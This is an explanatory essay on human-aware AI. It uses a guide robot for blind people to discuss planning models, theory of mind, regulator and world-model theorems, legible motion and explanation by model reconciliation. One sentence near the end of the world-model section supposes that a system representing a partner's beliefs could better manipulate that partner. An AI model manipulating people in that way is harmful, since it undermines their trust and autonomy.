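# Do autonomous systems need models of what people expect, require and intend?

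## What it means for a system to be human-aware

Human-aware AI is research on robots and software agents designed around the people they will meet. Such a system may need information about a person's beliefs, abilities and goals, and what that person thinks the system is doing. The field grew out of work on robots that share tasks with people. It takes some of its ideas from psychology and much of its mathematics from automated planning, the study of how a machine can find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

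A blind woman stands at a kerb, holding the harness of a guide robot. She hears traffic moving parallel to the crossing, infers that the lights are in her favour, and says "forward", but a car is running the red light. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) used nearly this case in proposing that researchers build a robot able to replace a guide dog. Guide dogs already face this situation. According to *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a web page from the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command, while the dog watches for cars that turn on red or run the lights. Trainers teach the dog to disobey until the way is clear.

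The command is the word "forward". The intent is her goal and her plan for reaching it, such as getting to a pharmacy by this crossing. Not being hit by a car is a constraint that holds whatever her errand, though she never states it. Her expectation can mean her prediction that the robot will start walking when she speaks, or her belief that it should stay put if a car is coming. If a car is coming and the robot stays put, it does what she thinks it should, but not what she predicted.

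Mirsky and Stone break the decision to refuse into five steps, starting from the standing objective of keeping the handler safe. A robot can be of some use without all of these steps. In *GuideNav* (Hwang, Giudice and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot led three blind or low-vision handlers and one blindfolded trainer over nearly five kilometres of outdoor routes, and the researchers intervened six times. But the robot followed stored images of a route that someone had taught it by remote control, and it had no separate component for planning a way round something unexpected.

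### Policies, rewards and planning models

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. Engineers can write it by hand or have the system learn it. A reward function gives outcomes a numerical score. For example, a guide robot might gain a point for each metre towards the destination and lose a thousand for a collision. Stuart Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that in reinforcement learning, designers supply the reward function and the machine learns a policy that maximises the total reward it can expect, usually giving later rewards less weight.

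Planning researchers more often write the task out. In the notation of Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a planning model is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the initial state, the goal, and the cost of each action. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Taking action *a* in state *s* therefore gives a new state:

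(*s* minus the facts *a* deletes) plus the facts *a* adds.

A plan is valid if it ends in a state that satisfies the goal, and optimal if no valid plan costs less.

In the crossing example, suppose the action "cross here" costs 1 and has two preconditions, "at the near kerb" and "road clear". Suppose "wait" also costs 1 and makes the road clear, and a detour by the footbridge costs 6. The handler's initial state contains "road clear", so her best plan is to cross now, at a cost of 1. The robot's initial state lacks that fact because its cameras show otherwise. In its model her plan is invalid, and the best plan is to wait and then cross, at a cost of 2. The two models have the same goal, actions and costs, and the plans conflict only because the models differ on whether the road is clear at the start.

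To understand the conflict, the robot would have to represent a belief that its own sensors contradict. Psychologists call the human version of this ability theory of mind, which means explaining and predicting what people do by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to them. In the Sally-Anne test, the classic test of theory of mind, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room, then watches Anne move the marble to a box. To say correctly where Sally will look, the child has to rely on Sally's false belief that the marble is still in the basket.

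### Three models

Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, an address calling on the field to take working with people seriously, separated the models involved:

- *The system's own model of the task* (M<sup>R</sup>), from which it plans. For the guide robot this covers the street, its own speed and reach, and the destination.
- *The person's model of the task* (M<sup>H</sup>), meaning her beliefs about the street, what she is able to do, and what she wants.
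- *The person's model of the system* (M<sup>R</sup><sub>h</sub>), meaning what she thinks the robot can sense, what it can do, and what it is aiming at.

The system has direct access only to its own model and must estimate the person's part in the task and how she sees the system. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) distinguishes the uses of these two estimates. A robot can use the first to fit its own part of the task around hers, and the second to anticipate how its plan will look to her. The person's model of the robot can also be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues note that it is a model of her expectations, and the robot may be unable to carry out the plans that follow from it.

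Suppose a guide robot stops at the kerb. If the handler believes it watches for cars, she will infer that one may be coming, but if she thinks it sometimes stalls, she will repeat the command. Only her model of the robot differs between the two cases, since the robot's behaviour and her beliefs about the street are the same. Guide-dog schools explicitly teach handlers a model of the dog. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* explains to new handlers that a dog near a moving car may stop, back up, keep its pace, speed up, or simply watch.

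A robot's own model can leave out hazards to people as well as people's beliefs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human*, studied obstacles such as branches and lamps that a knee-high robot can walk under but a standing adult cannot. Their robot discards every point above its own clearance height when it builds its map, so its planner doesn't account for a branch that will hit the handler in the face. They added a depth-sensing phone, worn on the person's chest, that can override the robot's steering. Six sighted people then walked a hallway blindfolded, past five obstacles, two of them hanging. They averaged 3.33 collisions unaided, 2.00 with the robot alone and 1.33 with the phone added. With only six people, and a standard deviation of 1.21 on the last figure, the evidence that the phone adds a benefit is suggestive at best. The phone also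 failed when some people bent down to follow the robot, which pointed the phone at the floor.

### The definition, and three terms it is easy to confuse with

In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) look for what researchers who use the label "human-aware" have in common. They trace its consistent use to 2005 work by Alami and colleagues on robots that plan tasks alongside people. They conclude that designers of human-aware systems explicitly acknowledge that the system will interact with people at some point in its life, and account for that interaction by considering what modelling of people it requires. Their contrasting example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose designers were focused on solving a problem, not on an end user.

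Both features concern design, and neither requires an explicit model of anyone. A designer who thinks about the people involved and decides that modelling them is unnecessary has still built a human-aware system. This definition is weak. Oddly, it allows two robots running the same code to differ in whether they are human-aware, depending on what their makers considered. A guide robot would qualify if its makers thought hard about blind handlers and concluded that it should always obey, even though it would lead the woman into the path of the car. Tulli and colleagues accept something like this. They write that a system can be human-aware without being effective at it, and that the most reliable way to find out whether it is effective is to test it with people.

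Human-centred AI is a much wider idea than human-awareness. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, presents it as a philosophy and a method for making AI that serves and empowers people and does not harm or replace them. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) identifies 78 distinct attributes of "human-centeredness" in the literature. A guide robot with a comfortable handle, a fair price and good privacy protection could arguably be called human-centred even if nobody had considered what its handler believes about the road.

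Tulli and colleagues use Russell's phrase "human-compatible" for problems of safety and ethics. Russell objects to giving machines fixed objectives, because people can seldom specify what they want completely and correctly. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. A machine built this way would have to model the person's preferences, so it would also be human-aware. But none of these three principles concerns what the person thinks of the machine.

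The phrase "human in the loop" began in control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to diagrams by Sheridan and colleagues, in which a person joins a circuit running from sensor to controller to actuator and back, and rightly objects that readers now learn little from the phrase about who controls what. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines it more tightly. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, even a routine sign-off, and on the loop if the system acts by default and the person can only stop, change or override it. Hwang and colleagues want a guide robot to halt within a stride of the kerb and let the traveller feel for the edge with a foot and decide when to go. She is then in the loop at crossings and on the loop along the pavement, where the robot steers and she can tug it back. Both terms describe only whose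 action the decision depends on, so a robot could wait for "forward" at every kerb and still contain no information about the traveller.

### Supervisor, teammate, end user

Which model matters most depends on what the person is doing, and Tulli and colleagues sort this into three roles. A supervisor or teacher oversees the system and corrects it, so the critical model is the person's model of the system. A trainer who wrongly thinks the robot has missed a tree root will spend the lesson correcting a mistake it was not making. For an end user, who simply benefits from the service, the person's own goals, beliefs and abilities come first. Teammates need both: each has to anticipate the other's next move while planning their own. (The same scheme has hostile counterparts, in the attacker, the rival and the target.)

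One person can hold several of these roles, and a blind handler usually does. In guide-dog work, according to The Seeing Eye's *Access & Advocacy*, the person decides where to go and how to get there, and the dog guides safely along the chosen route. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, cites video research comparing a guide dog with a remotely operated robot dog, in which traveller and guide achieved successful navigation jointly. If that is right, a designer who treats the handler purely as an end user to be taken to a destination will focus on the destination and neglect her understanding of the robot, which she relies on when it stops without warning.

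Handlers also differ in what they want from a guide robot, so one model won't fit them all. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (Kim, Walker et al., 2025) describes a study in which 18 blind or low-vision people walked with a four-legged robot that used two different gaits. Of the 12 who had a view on how readily the robot should give way when pushed or pulled, nine wanted it to yield less because a guide that gave way felt unreliable. Yet three participants liked the more yielding gait because they could stop or redirect the robot. The paper concludes that users should be able to adjust how readily the robot yields.

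### What researchers have modelled so far

Tulli and colleagues used their scheme to review recent work on systems that make sequences of decisions and involve people. They searched Semantic Scholar for papers published between 2020 and 2023 at four major AI conferences (AAAI, IJCAI, ECAI and ICAPS) and found 312. Screening cut these to 66, and a second round, which kept only papers that at least two of the three authors found relevant, left 46.

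One review examined which aspects of a person each paper modelled, using three dimensions that *Human-Aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) treats as the main asymmetries between people and machines. The first is knowledge, such as a robot's handler believing that the road is clear. The second is inference, which is how she gets from what she knows to a plan. The third is vocabulary. She may think of a place as "the corner by the bakery", while the robot represents it as a series of stored images.

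The great majority of papers modelled knowledge, mostly the person's knowledge of the task. Few modelled inference. The most widely used tool for modelling it assumes that people usually choose the better option and err at random, which Tulli and colleagues describe as known to be insufficient in many cases. Vocabulary was modelled least, with two papers cited as exceptions. Most papers cast the person as an end user, and very little work addressed the person's model of the system. Most systems also relied on fixed assumptions that their designers had built in, for instance that drivers differ in their priorities, and had no explicit model of a person.

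Tests with people were rare. The review cites eight papers for user studies, about one in six, and even that count may be too high. For one of the eight, the review reports how far predicted movements strayed from actual ones, which measures prediction accuracy rather than whether the system helped anyone.

These findings need to be read with some care because, apart from the user studies, Tulli and colleagues mostly give proportions in words, not counts. Their keywords were loose enough to include a paper on predicting a shopper's next basket. They also covered only four conferences over about three years, and they expect that robotics and multi-agent venues would have supplied more examples of teammates and supervisors. Still, the gap around the person's model of the system is probably real. A paper on theory of mind in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*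 (2026) identifies work on how people model AI as the most closely related to its own. It cites two specific models of that kind, from 2019 and 2024, one before and one after the years the review covered.

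## The argument that automation must model the people it works with

Under Tulli and colleagues' definition, a system can be human-aware without having a model of anyone. An older and stronger view, which developed around cockpit automation, is that automation cannot work well with people unless it has some model of them.

### From cockpits to teams

By 1991 highly automated airliners with two-person crews had been in service for ten years. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines written at NASA, saw no evidence that these aircraft had made flying less safe. But Billings worried about a new class of accident. On two flights, an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 approaching Bangalore, the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was incompatible with safe flight in the circumstances.

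His guidelines start from the premise that pilots must be in command. To command, they must be involved, and to be involved, they must be informed. Pilots and automation must also be able to monitor each other, because either can fail. The last principle is that each element of the system must know the others' intent, since a monitor cannot spot a mistake without knowing what the operator was trying to do. In certain phases of flight, the MD-11's automation already tried to infer what the pilots intended, and adjusted the aircraft and engines to fit the recommended procedure.

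In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues extended the requirement from monitoring, which was Billings's concern, to teamwork in general. They argue that people who work together enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly tacit agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, might switch on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the usual rules no longer predict what the car will do. To meet several of the ten challenges, a machine must do its part in this agreement. It should model its partners' intentions and actions well enough to tell whether they are in trouble, predict what they will do next, and understand what a pause or a quickening pace means.

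Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could enter fully into such a compact. They also warned that the more a system adapts to its operator's way of working, the harder it may be for the operator to predict.

In a 2018 address, Kambhampati made this argument for AI as a whole. He said that early systems relied on people to make up for the systems' limitations, so the people had to be "AI-aware". He pointed to human collaboration, in which each partner forms a rough model of the other's goals and abilities. A machine that did the same would need changes at almost every stage, from estimating the state of the world to choosing an action. Johnson and Vera (2019) added that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs collaborative skills.

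This tradition rests on accident reports, long experience of people at work, and an analogy with human teams. It doesn't lay its argument out as a deduction, but one can reconstruct it in four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on what people expect, require and intend.
2. These things vary too much for designers to settle the right action in advance.
3. To respond to something that varies, a system needs an internal state that varies with it.
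4. An internal state of that kind is a model of the person.

If all four are true, any system that reliably acts appropriately among people has a model of them.

I think premise 1 survives the objection that the facts often determine what a machine should do, whatever anyone thinks. If a car is running the light, the guide robot should stay at the kerb even if its handler is sure the road is clear. But it should stay because she does not want to be hit, and that is a fact about her. Her beliefs matter too, because if she can't tell why the robot has stopped, she may let go of the harness and step out alone.

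The example casts doubt on premise 2, though, because nearly everyone shares her wish not to be hit, so a designer can provide for it without knowing anything specific about her.

### Fences, fixed rules and stop buttons

A fence around a factory robot protects everyone outside it, and the robot doesn't need to know who they are. Fixed rules can also work without a fence. Airliners began carrying ground proximity warning systems in 1975, and Billings reports a sharp decline since then in accidents where crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. The alarm needs no information about individual pilots, because no crew wants to crash. Similarly, the guide robot could refuse "forward" by following a rule against stepping off the kerb when a car is approaching, which requires a model of the traffic but not of the handler.

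A stop button lets the person handle the variation herself, by pressing it whenever the machine's behaviour no longer suits her. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) emphasise more generally that people need to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it fluently. Neither of these requires the machine to model the person. But they help only if she notices that something is wrong, and the handler at the kerb won't know to press a button for a car she hasn't heard.

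Fixed rules work poorly when the same situation calls for different actions with different people. Automation can compensate for ice on a wing so smoothly that the crew learns of the problem only when the system is near its limits. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a set threshold. According to Klein and colleagues, rigid thresholds typically trip too early or too late, so the machine interrupts too often or stays silent too long. They give no figures, and the ground proximity alarm looks like a counterexample. It probably works because crews agree on when they need a warning about terrain, whereas the right time for an icing warning depends on what the crew already knows and how busy it is.

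So premise 2 is false of constraints that almost everyone shares, but true of most intents and many expectations. These often depend on details that the manufacturer can't write into a rule in advance, such as the address of the handler's pharmacy.

### Asking, and reading cues

If the robot asks her where she wants to go, it has to store her answer until they arrive, and the stored address is an internal state that varies with her intent. If it stored nothing, it would have to ask again at every corner, and Klein and colleagues list limiting the effort these exchanges take among their ten challenges. Asking is a way of acquiring the internal state, so it does not refute premise 3.

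A better objection is that a system can respond to people's cues as they come, without modelling the people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to test this view mathematically in *General agents contain world models*. On Brooks's view, an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without building up a representation of its surroundings. A robot that gives way whenever its handler tugs the harness needs only a link from a force sensor to its legs. The sensor reading varies with what the handler wants, but the robot retains nothing about what she wanted once she lets go.

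This works as long as the cue is present when the robot has to act and always means the same thing. A second "forward" is harder to interpret. She may not have realised that the robot stopped on purpose, or she may know about the car and think it has passed. To tell these apart, the robot would need at least a record of whether it had explained the stop.

Cues can also come too late. The cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) illustrate this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* with a cow in a stream of icy air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. If the body reacted only to falling blood temperature, the blood would have to cool first. A regulator that acts only after an error can never eliminate error completely. Similarly, a robot that waits for a tug can recover from a wrong turn, but the tug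 would come too late if the error were a step into traffic.

Premise 3 therefore holds when the relevant information arrives before the moment of action, or when a cue is ambiguous without its history. In other cases, it holds only if a momentary sensor reading counts as an internal state.

### How little can count as a model

If a sensor reading counts as a model, the word "model" means very little. For example, if a terrain alarm stayed silent while the landing gear was down, on the assumption that the crew meant to land, the position of a lever would be a model of the crew's intent.

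In the broad sense, a model of a person is anything inside a system that carries information about her beliefs, abilities, goals or likely actions and affects what the system does. Premise 4 is then true almost by definition, but the conclusion is modest. A stored address is enough to satisfy it, so it does not justify adding a separate component that represents what the handler believes about the robot.

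Kambhampati allows for a spectrum of models, from fully causal to shallow and correlational. A shallow model might record that this handler usually turns left at the bakery. A causal model would represent that she turns left because she is going to the pharmacy and believes it is open, so it could predict what she would do if she learned that the pharmacy had closed. The four premises don't determine which kind of model a system needs. Several theorems are relevant to that question and to premise 3.

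### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper is the boldest version of the claim. In their setup, *S* is the state of the system, such as the positions of aircraft around an airport, and *R* is what the regulator does. Together they determine an outcome, *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

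which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more scattered. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower *H*(*Z*).

To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, which is impossible because the regulator is already optimal. So all the actions it might take in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes exactly one action in each state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some mapping *h*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of the system.

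This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that its notion of a model is "rather silly", because a regulator that just copied its input would qualify. Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that ignored its input would also qualify, since *h* can assign the same action to every state. For example, a guide robot that never left the kerb would keep its handler out of the road whatever the traffic did, and it would count as a model of the traffic. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a robot that took its handler to the same wrong address every day would achieve the lowest possible entropy.

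The word "every" is also too strong, because the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge. The proof also lets the regulator's action depend directly on the true state, so it doesn't address how the regulator would find out what that state is. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a later blog post, calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Conant and Ashby saw this danger themselves, remarking that one might seem able to assert almost anything and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions".

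Wentworth offers a repair that supports premise 3 better. His regulator receives data about the system and has to decide what to remember before it learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal play is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. The analogy with a guide robot is fairly direct, since a robot that learns about its handler before it knows what she will ask for has to keep whatever might matter. However, the result assumes optimal play and minimal memory, which real robots don't have.

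### World models in capable agents

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace optimality with competence. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The agent observes the state fully. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kerb, then the bakery, then the pharmacy, or a choice between such sequences. The horizon *n* is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The agent satisfies a regret bound δ if, for every goal within that horizon,

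P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

They prove that for any *n* greater than 1, the agent's policy alone is enough to estimate the probability *P* of each transition, with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at a horizon of 11 and about 0.07 at a horizon of 101.

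The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's handler slows down with probability 0.35 each time the robot does. Over 20 such occasions, the robot can choose between two goals, that she slows at most *k* times or that she slows more than *k* times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. As *k* rises from 0 to 20, the better choice changes from "more than" to "at most". An optimal agent switches at *k* = 7, and 7 out of 20 is 0.35. To choose well across all the bets, its policy must encode that probability.

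The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could recover the probabilities from it. The robot that yields to each tug is close to being myopic. The guarantee also excludes agents that fail completely at some longer goals, although in experiments with a 20-state environment the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from such agents.

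Rare events are a bigger gap in the argument. With the same δ and a horizon of 101, the theorem permits an error of about 0.015 in the probability of an event whose true probability is 0.01, so the agent's policy could treat the event as impossible. A handler's rare missteps may be the ones that matter for her safety. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

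### When part of the environment is a person

If the handler's position and movements are part of the environment's state, the theorem also applies to them. A robot that is good at many long tasks with her would have to encode how likely she is to slow, turn or let go in each situation, which is already a model of a person in the broad sense.

However, these assumptions fit people badly. A handler learns, so her responses to the robot change. Including her beliefs in the state would account for this, but the robot would then no longer fully observe the state. Some changes of state also cannot be reversed, such as a woman being injured by a car.

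*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement of full observation. Its proof also covers agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. This might seem to imply that, if the handler's beliefs are a hidden part of the state, a sufficiently competent agent must encode how its actions change them.

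But in this proof the goals refer to hidden states. The goal "she comes to believe the road is unsafe" would be achieved if she came to believe it, even if the robot had no way of knowing. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and leaves open how much such an agent would still have to know. Goals about what the agent can observe are more realistic, since designers can usually score a robot only on what they can measure, such as arrivals and collisions.

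A second difficulty is that, after its first move, the optimal policy in the proof acts at random and ignores its observations. Such an agent could encode how often handlers change their minds without tracking whether its current handler has. Working with her requires an estimate of what she believes now, which the theorem doesn't provide. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail altogether if slowness carried a penalty, as it would for someone trying to get to a pharmacy.

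Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, allow for hidden states from the start and ask for competence at only one task. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the pair never leaves once inside. Given such a set, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany each internal state *x* of the agent:

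ψ(*x*) = { *y* : (*x*, *y*) is in the set }.

The observer can treat this list as what the agent "believes" when it is in state *x*. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always update consistently with what the agent senses. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model, though the model may be trivial. A doorstop's attributed belief never changes because it has only one internal state, while a detective's attributed beliefs change as each clue changes the detective's internal state. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should begin by building a model.

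Applied to the kerb, their theorem shows how little a robot may need to represent about its handler to succeed. Suppose a robot has two internal states, "waiting" and "walking", and waits whenever a car is coming. If its only task is to keep the handler out of the car's path, and she stays put when it does, it can be in the same "waiting" state whether or not she has noticed the car. An observer would then attribute to the robot beliefs about the traffic but none about what she knows. Now suppose that she steps out alone whenever a stop puzzles her, but stays put if the robot explains it, and that explaining every stop would delay her too much. To succeed, the robot has to explain some stops and not others, so something in it has to vary with what she knows. Even then, it might rely on a shallow cue, such as a tug on the harness. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems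 go further and represent a partner's beliefs. A system that did so might also be better at manipulating that partner.

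## Expectations: what people think the system will do

A guide robot could estimate what its handler believes about it and plan with her expectations in mind. But at the kerb, what she predicted the robot would do differed from what she thought it should do. The two also differ when a robot has bad habits.

People can expect a system to do something they don't want it to do. A robot might lead its handler diagonally across every side street instead of straight from kerb to kerb. After a month she would predict this, but she would still think it should cross straight, because the diagonal keeps her in the road for longer. If it crossed straight one day, she would be surprised, even though that is what she wants. A robot that planned only to match her predictions would keep crossing diagonally, and no explanation would help, because her beliefs about the robot are already correct.

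Planning researchers don't always specify which kind of expectation they mean. Sreedharan and colleagues define explicability as how close a plan is to the observer's expectations, by which they usually mean her predictions. But they also suggest that designers could build the person's model from local norms or protocols in homes and factories, where people have a clear idea of how a task should go. Such a model would contain straight crossings no matter how often the robot cut the corner. Explicability based on predictions cannot distinguish a good habit from a bad one. Unstated rules of conduct therefore need separate treatment, because they apply to the robot whether or not anyone predicts it will follow them.

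### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Two related ideas, legibility and predictability, came from research on how robots move. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa defined both in 2013. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal from it. It is predictable if it matches what she would expect of a robot whose goal she already knows. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, express the difference in conditional probabilities:

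- legible motion maximises P(goal | motion)
- predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal)

Bayes' rule connects them, since P(goal | motion) is proportional to P(motion | goal) × P(goal). Suppose a friend watches the robot lead its handler across a square towards either a pharmacy or the bakery next door, and thinks the two equally likely. She thinks a robot heading for the pharmacy has a 60% chance of walking straight ahead and a 10% chance of swinging wide to the left. For the bakery, she puts these chances at 50% and 1%. Walking straight is more predictable, but it leaves her only 55% sure that the goal is the pharmacy. The wide swing would make her 91% sure, though she would seldom predict it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes the same trade-off for exaggerated motion in general.

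Explicability came later, from research on planning whole tasks. The simplest definition, given in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), is that a behaviour is explicable if it is one of the plans the person would have expected. In *Explicability?* (2018), Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues tried to clarify the terms. An explicable plan is close to what the observer expects given a known goal, and a legible plan reduces her uncertainty about which goal the robot is pursuing. A predictable plan leaves few ways of finishing once she has seen its first steps. Dragan's group used "predictability" differently, for something closer to what planning researchers call explicability.

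Under the planners' definitions, a plan can be explicable without being predictable. If two routes round a block are equally short, neither would surprise the handler, but she can't tell which one the robot will take. Conversely, if the robot turns into an alley with a single exit, she may be puzzled, but from then on she knows where it is going.

Legibility also depends on what the observer needs to know. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way, running five controllers in turn. One made the robot's destination obvious. Three signalled the side on which it would pass, and two of these adapted to the person's own movements. The fifth signalled nothing. People rated the two adaptive controllers most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66 on a nine-point scale, against 5.05 for no signal and 4.62 for the destination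 signal. The difference between the last two was not significant. People also walked least smoothly with the destination signal. This makes sense, because they could already guess that a robot coming down a hallway was heading for the other end.

However, when people were asked directly how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading, their answers did not differ significantly between controllers. The study is therefore better evidence that signalling helps people coordinate than that it helps them infer intent. In a second experiment with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

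A robot can also use legible motion to reveal its estimate of what the person wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people steering towards one of two objects while a program inferred which one they wanted and helped them reach it. In a simulation, each trial paused halfway and the 20 participants said which object they thought the program had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, compared with 96% with legible assistance and 99% at a stronger setting. On a real robot arm with 15 people, legible assistance cut the effort people put into the controls by 27% but made each reach take 12% longer.

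The gain in understanding is large, but the two objects were almost in line, so ordinary assistance was bound to be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues also did not test cases where the robot was confident but wrong. Clear motion might help a person notice such a mistake, but a robot that takes more control when it is confident would also be harder to overrule. Participants in these experiments could also see the robot or its path, while a blind handler would have to feel the difference through the harness.

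### Planning in two models

Explicable planning is a way of making a robot's behaviour closer to what a person predicts. It has three steps:

1. The robot finds plans that reach the goal in its own model, M<sup>R</sup>. It rejects any plan that fails there, however natural the plan would look to the person.
2. It scores each remaining plan in its estimate of her model of it, M<sup>R</sup><sub>h</sub>. A simple score is the gap between what the plan would cost if her model were right and the cost of the best plan in her model.
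3. It chooses the plan π that minimises its own cost plus a weight *w* times that gap:

C(π, M<sup>R</sup>) + *w* × [C(π, M<sup>R</sup><sub>h</sub>) − C*(M<sup>R</sup><sub>h</sub>)],

where C* is the lowest cost of any plan in the model. If *w* is 2, the robot will walk up to two extra minutes to remove one minute of apparent waste. Sreedharan and colleagues extend the formula by adding the cost of any explanation the robot gives and measuring the gap in the person's model after she has heard it.

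Suppose the pharmacy is on the far side of a railway line. The handler believes the bridge takes 5 minutes and the underpass 9. The robot's map shows that the bridge is closed and that a diversion makes that route 14 minutes. Both models give 9 minutes for the underpass. An explanation takes one minute.

| Option | Robot's cost | Gap in her model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the underpass silently | 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 + 4*w* |
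| Follow the route she expects | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Explain, then take the underpass | 1 + 9 | 0 | 10 |

Once she knows about the closure, the underpass is the best route in her model too, so the gap disappears. Explaining is better than silently taking the underpass when 9 + 4*w* is more than 10, or *w* is above 0.25. It is better than taking the expected route for any *w*. If the robot can't explain, perhaps because the street is too loud, it should take the underpass silently if *w* is below 1.25 and the expected route if *w* is above that.

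These thresholds assume a single trip. If the bridge stays closed for ten trips and she never finds out for herself, one explanation removes the gap on all ten, and explaining is the better choice when *w* exceeds 0.025.

The cost gap is only a rough measure of surprise, because it is zero for any route that would take 5 minutes in her model, even one through streets she would never have thought of. Sreedharan and colleagues describe other measures that compare the steps of the plans. One is the fraction of all the distinct actions in two plans that appear in only one of them. If both plans include "leave the house" and "enter the pharmacy", but one includes "cross the bridge" and the other "take the underpass", they share two of the four actions, so the distance between them is 0.5.

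A plan can also become more or less surprising as the planner adds actions. In an example from the same book, a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Only the last action looks odd. A planner therefore can't stop at the first plan whose early actions look natural, and may have to keep searching, within a limit on plan cost, for a less surprising one.

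All of this requires an estimate of the person's model. If the robot has none, it can learn a substitute from examples in which people label each action with the task it seems to serve. The robot then treats an action as inexplicable if people would leave it unlabelled. Chakraborti and colleagues rightly object that someone may see what an action is for without having expected it. They also question how well a model learned from a crowd will fit an individual.

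### Explanation as model reconciliation

In the bridge example, telling the person that the bridge is closed corrects the belief that made the underpass look wrong. In this kind of explanation, called model reconciliation, the robot keeps the plan that is best in its own model and corrects the person's model until the plan is best in that model too. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) presents explanation and expected behaviour as complementary, because both reduce the mismatch between the robot's model and the user's expectations.

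The robot could describe its entire model, but the handler doesn't want to hear about every closed road in the city. To find a shorter explanation, a program starts with her model and corrects one difference from the robot's model at a time, working out the best plan again after each correction. It tries smaller sets of corrections first and stops when the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The result is a *minimally complete explanation*, the shortest one after which she can find no better plan.

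Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Its tuck action does both. To carry a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. A person who doesn't know about these requirements sees the tuck as a wasted step. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

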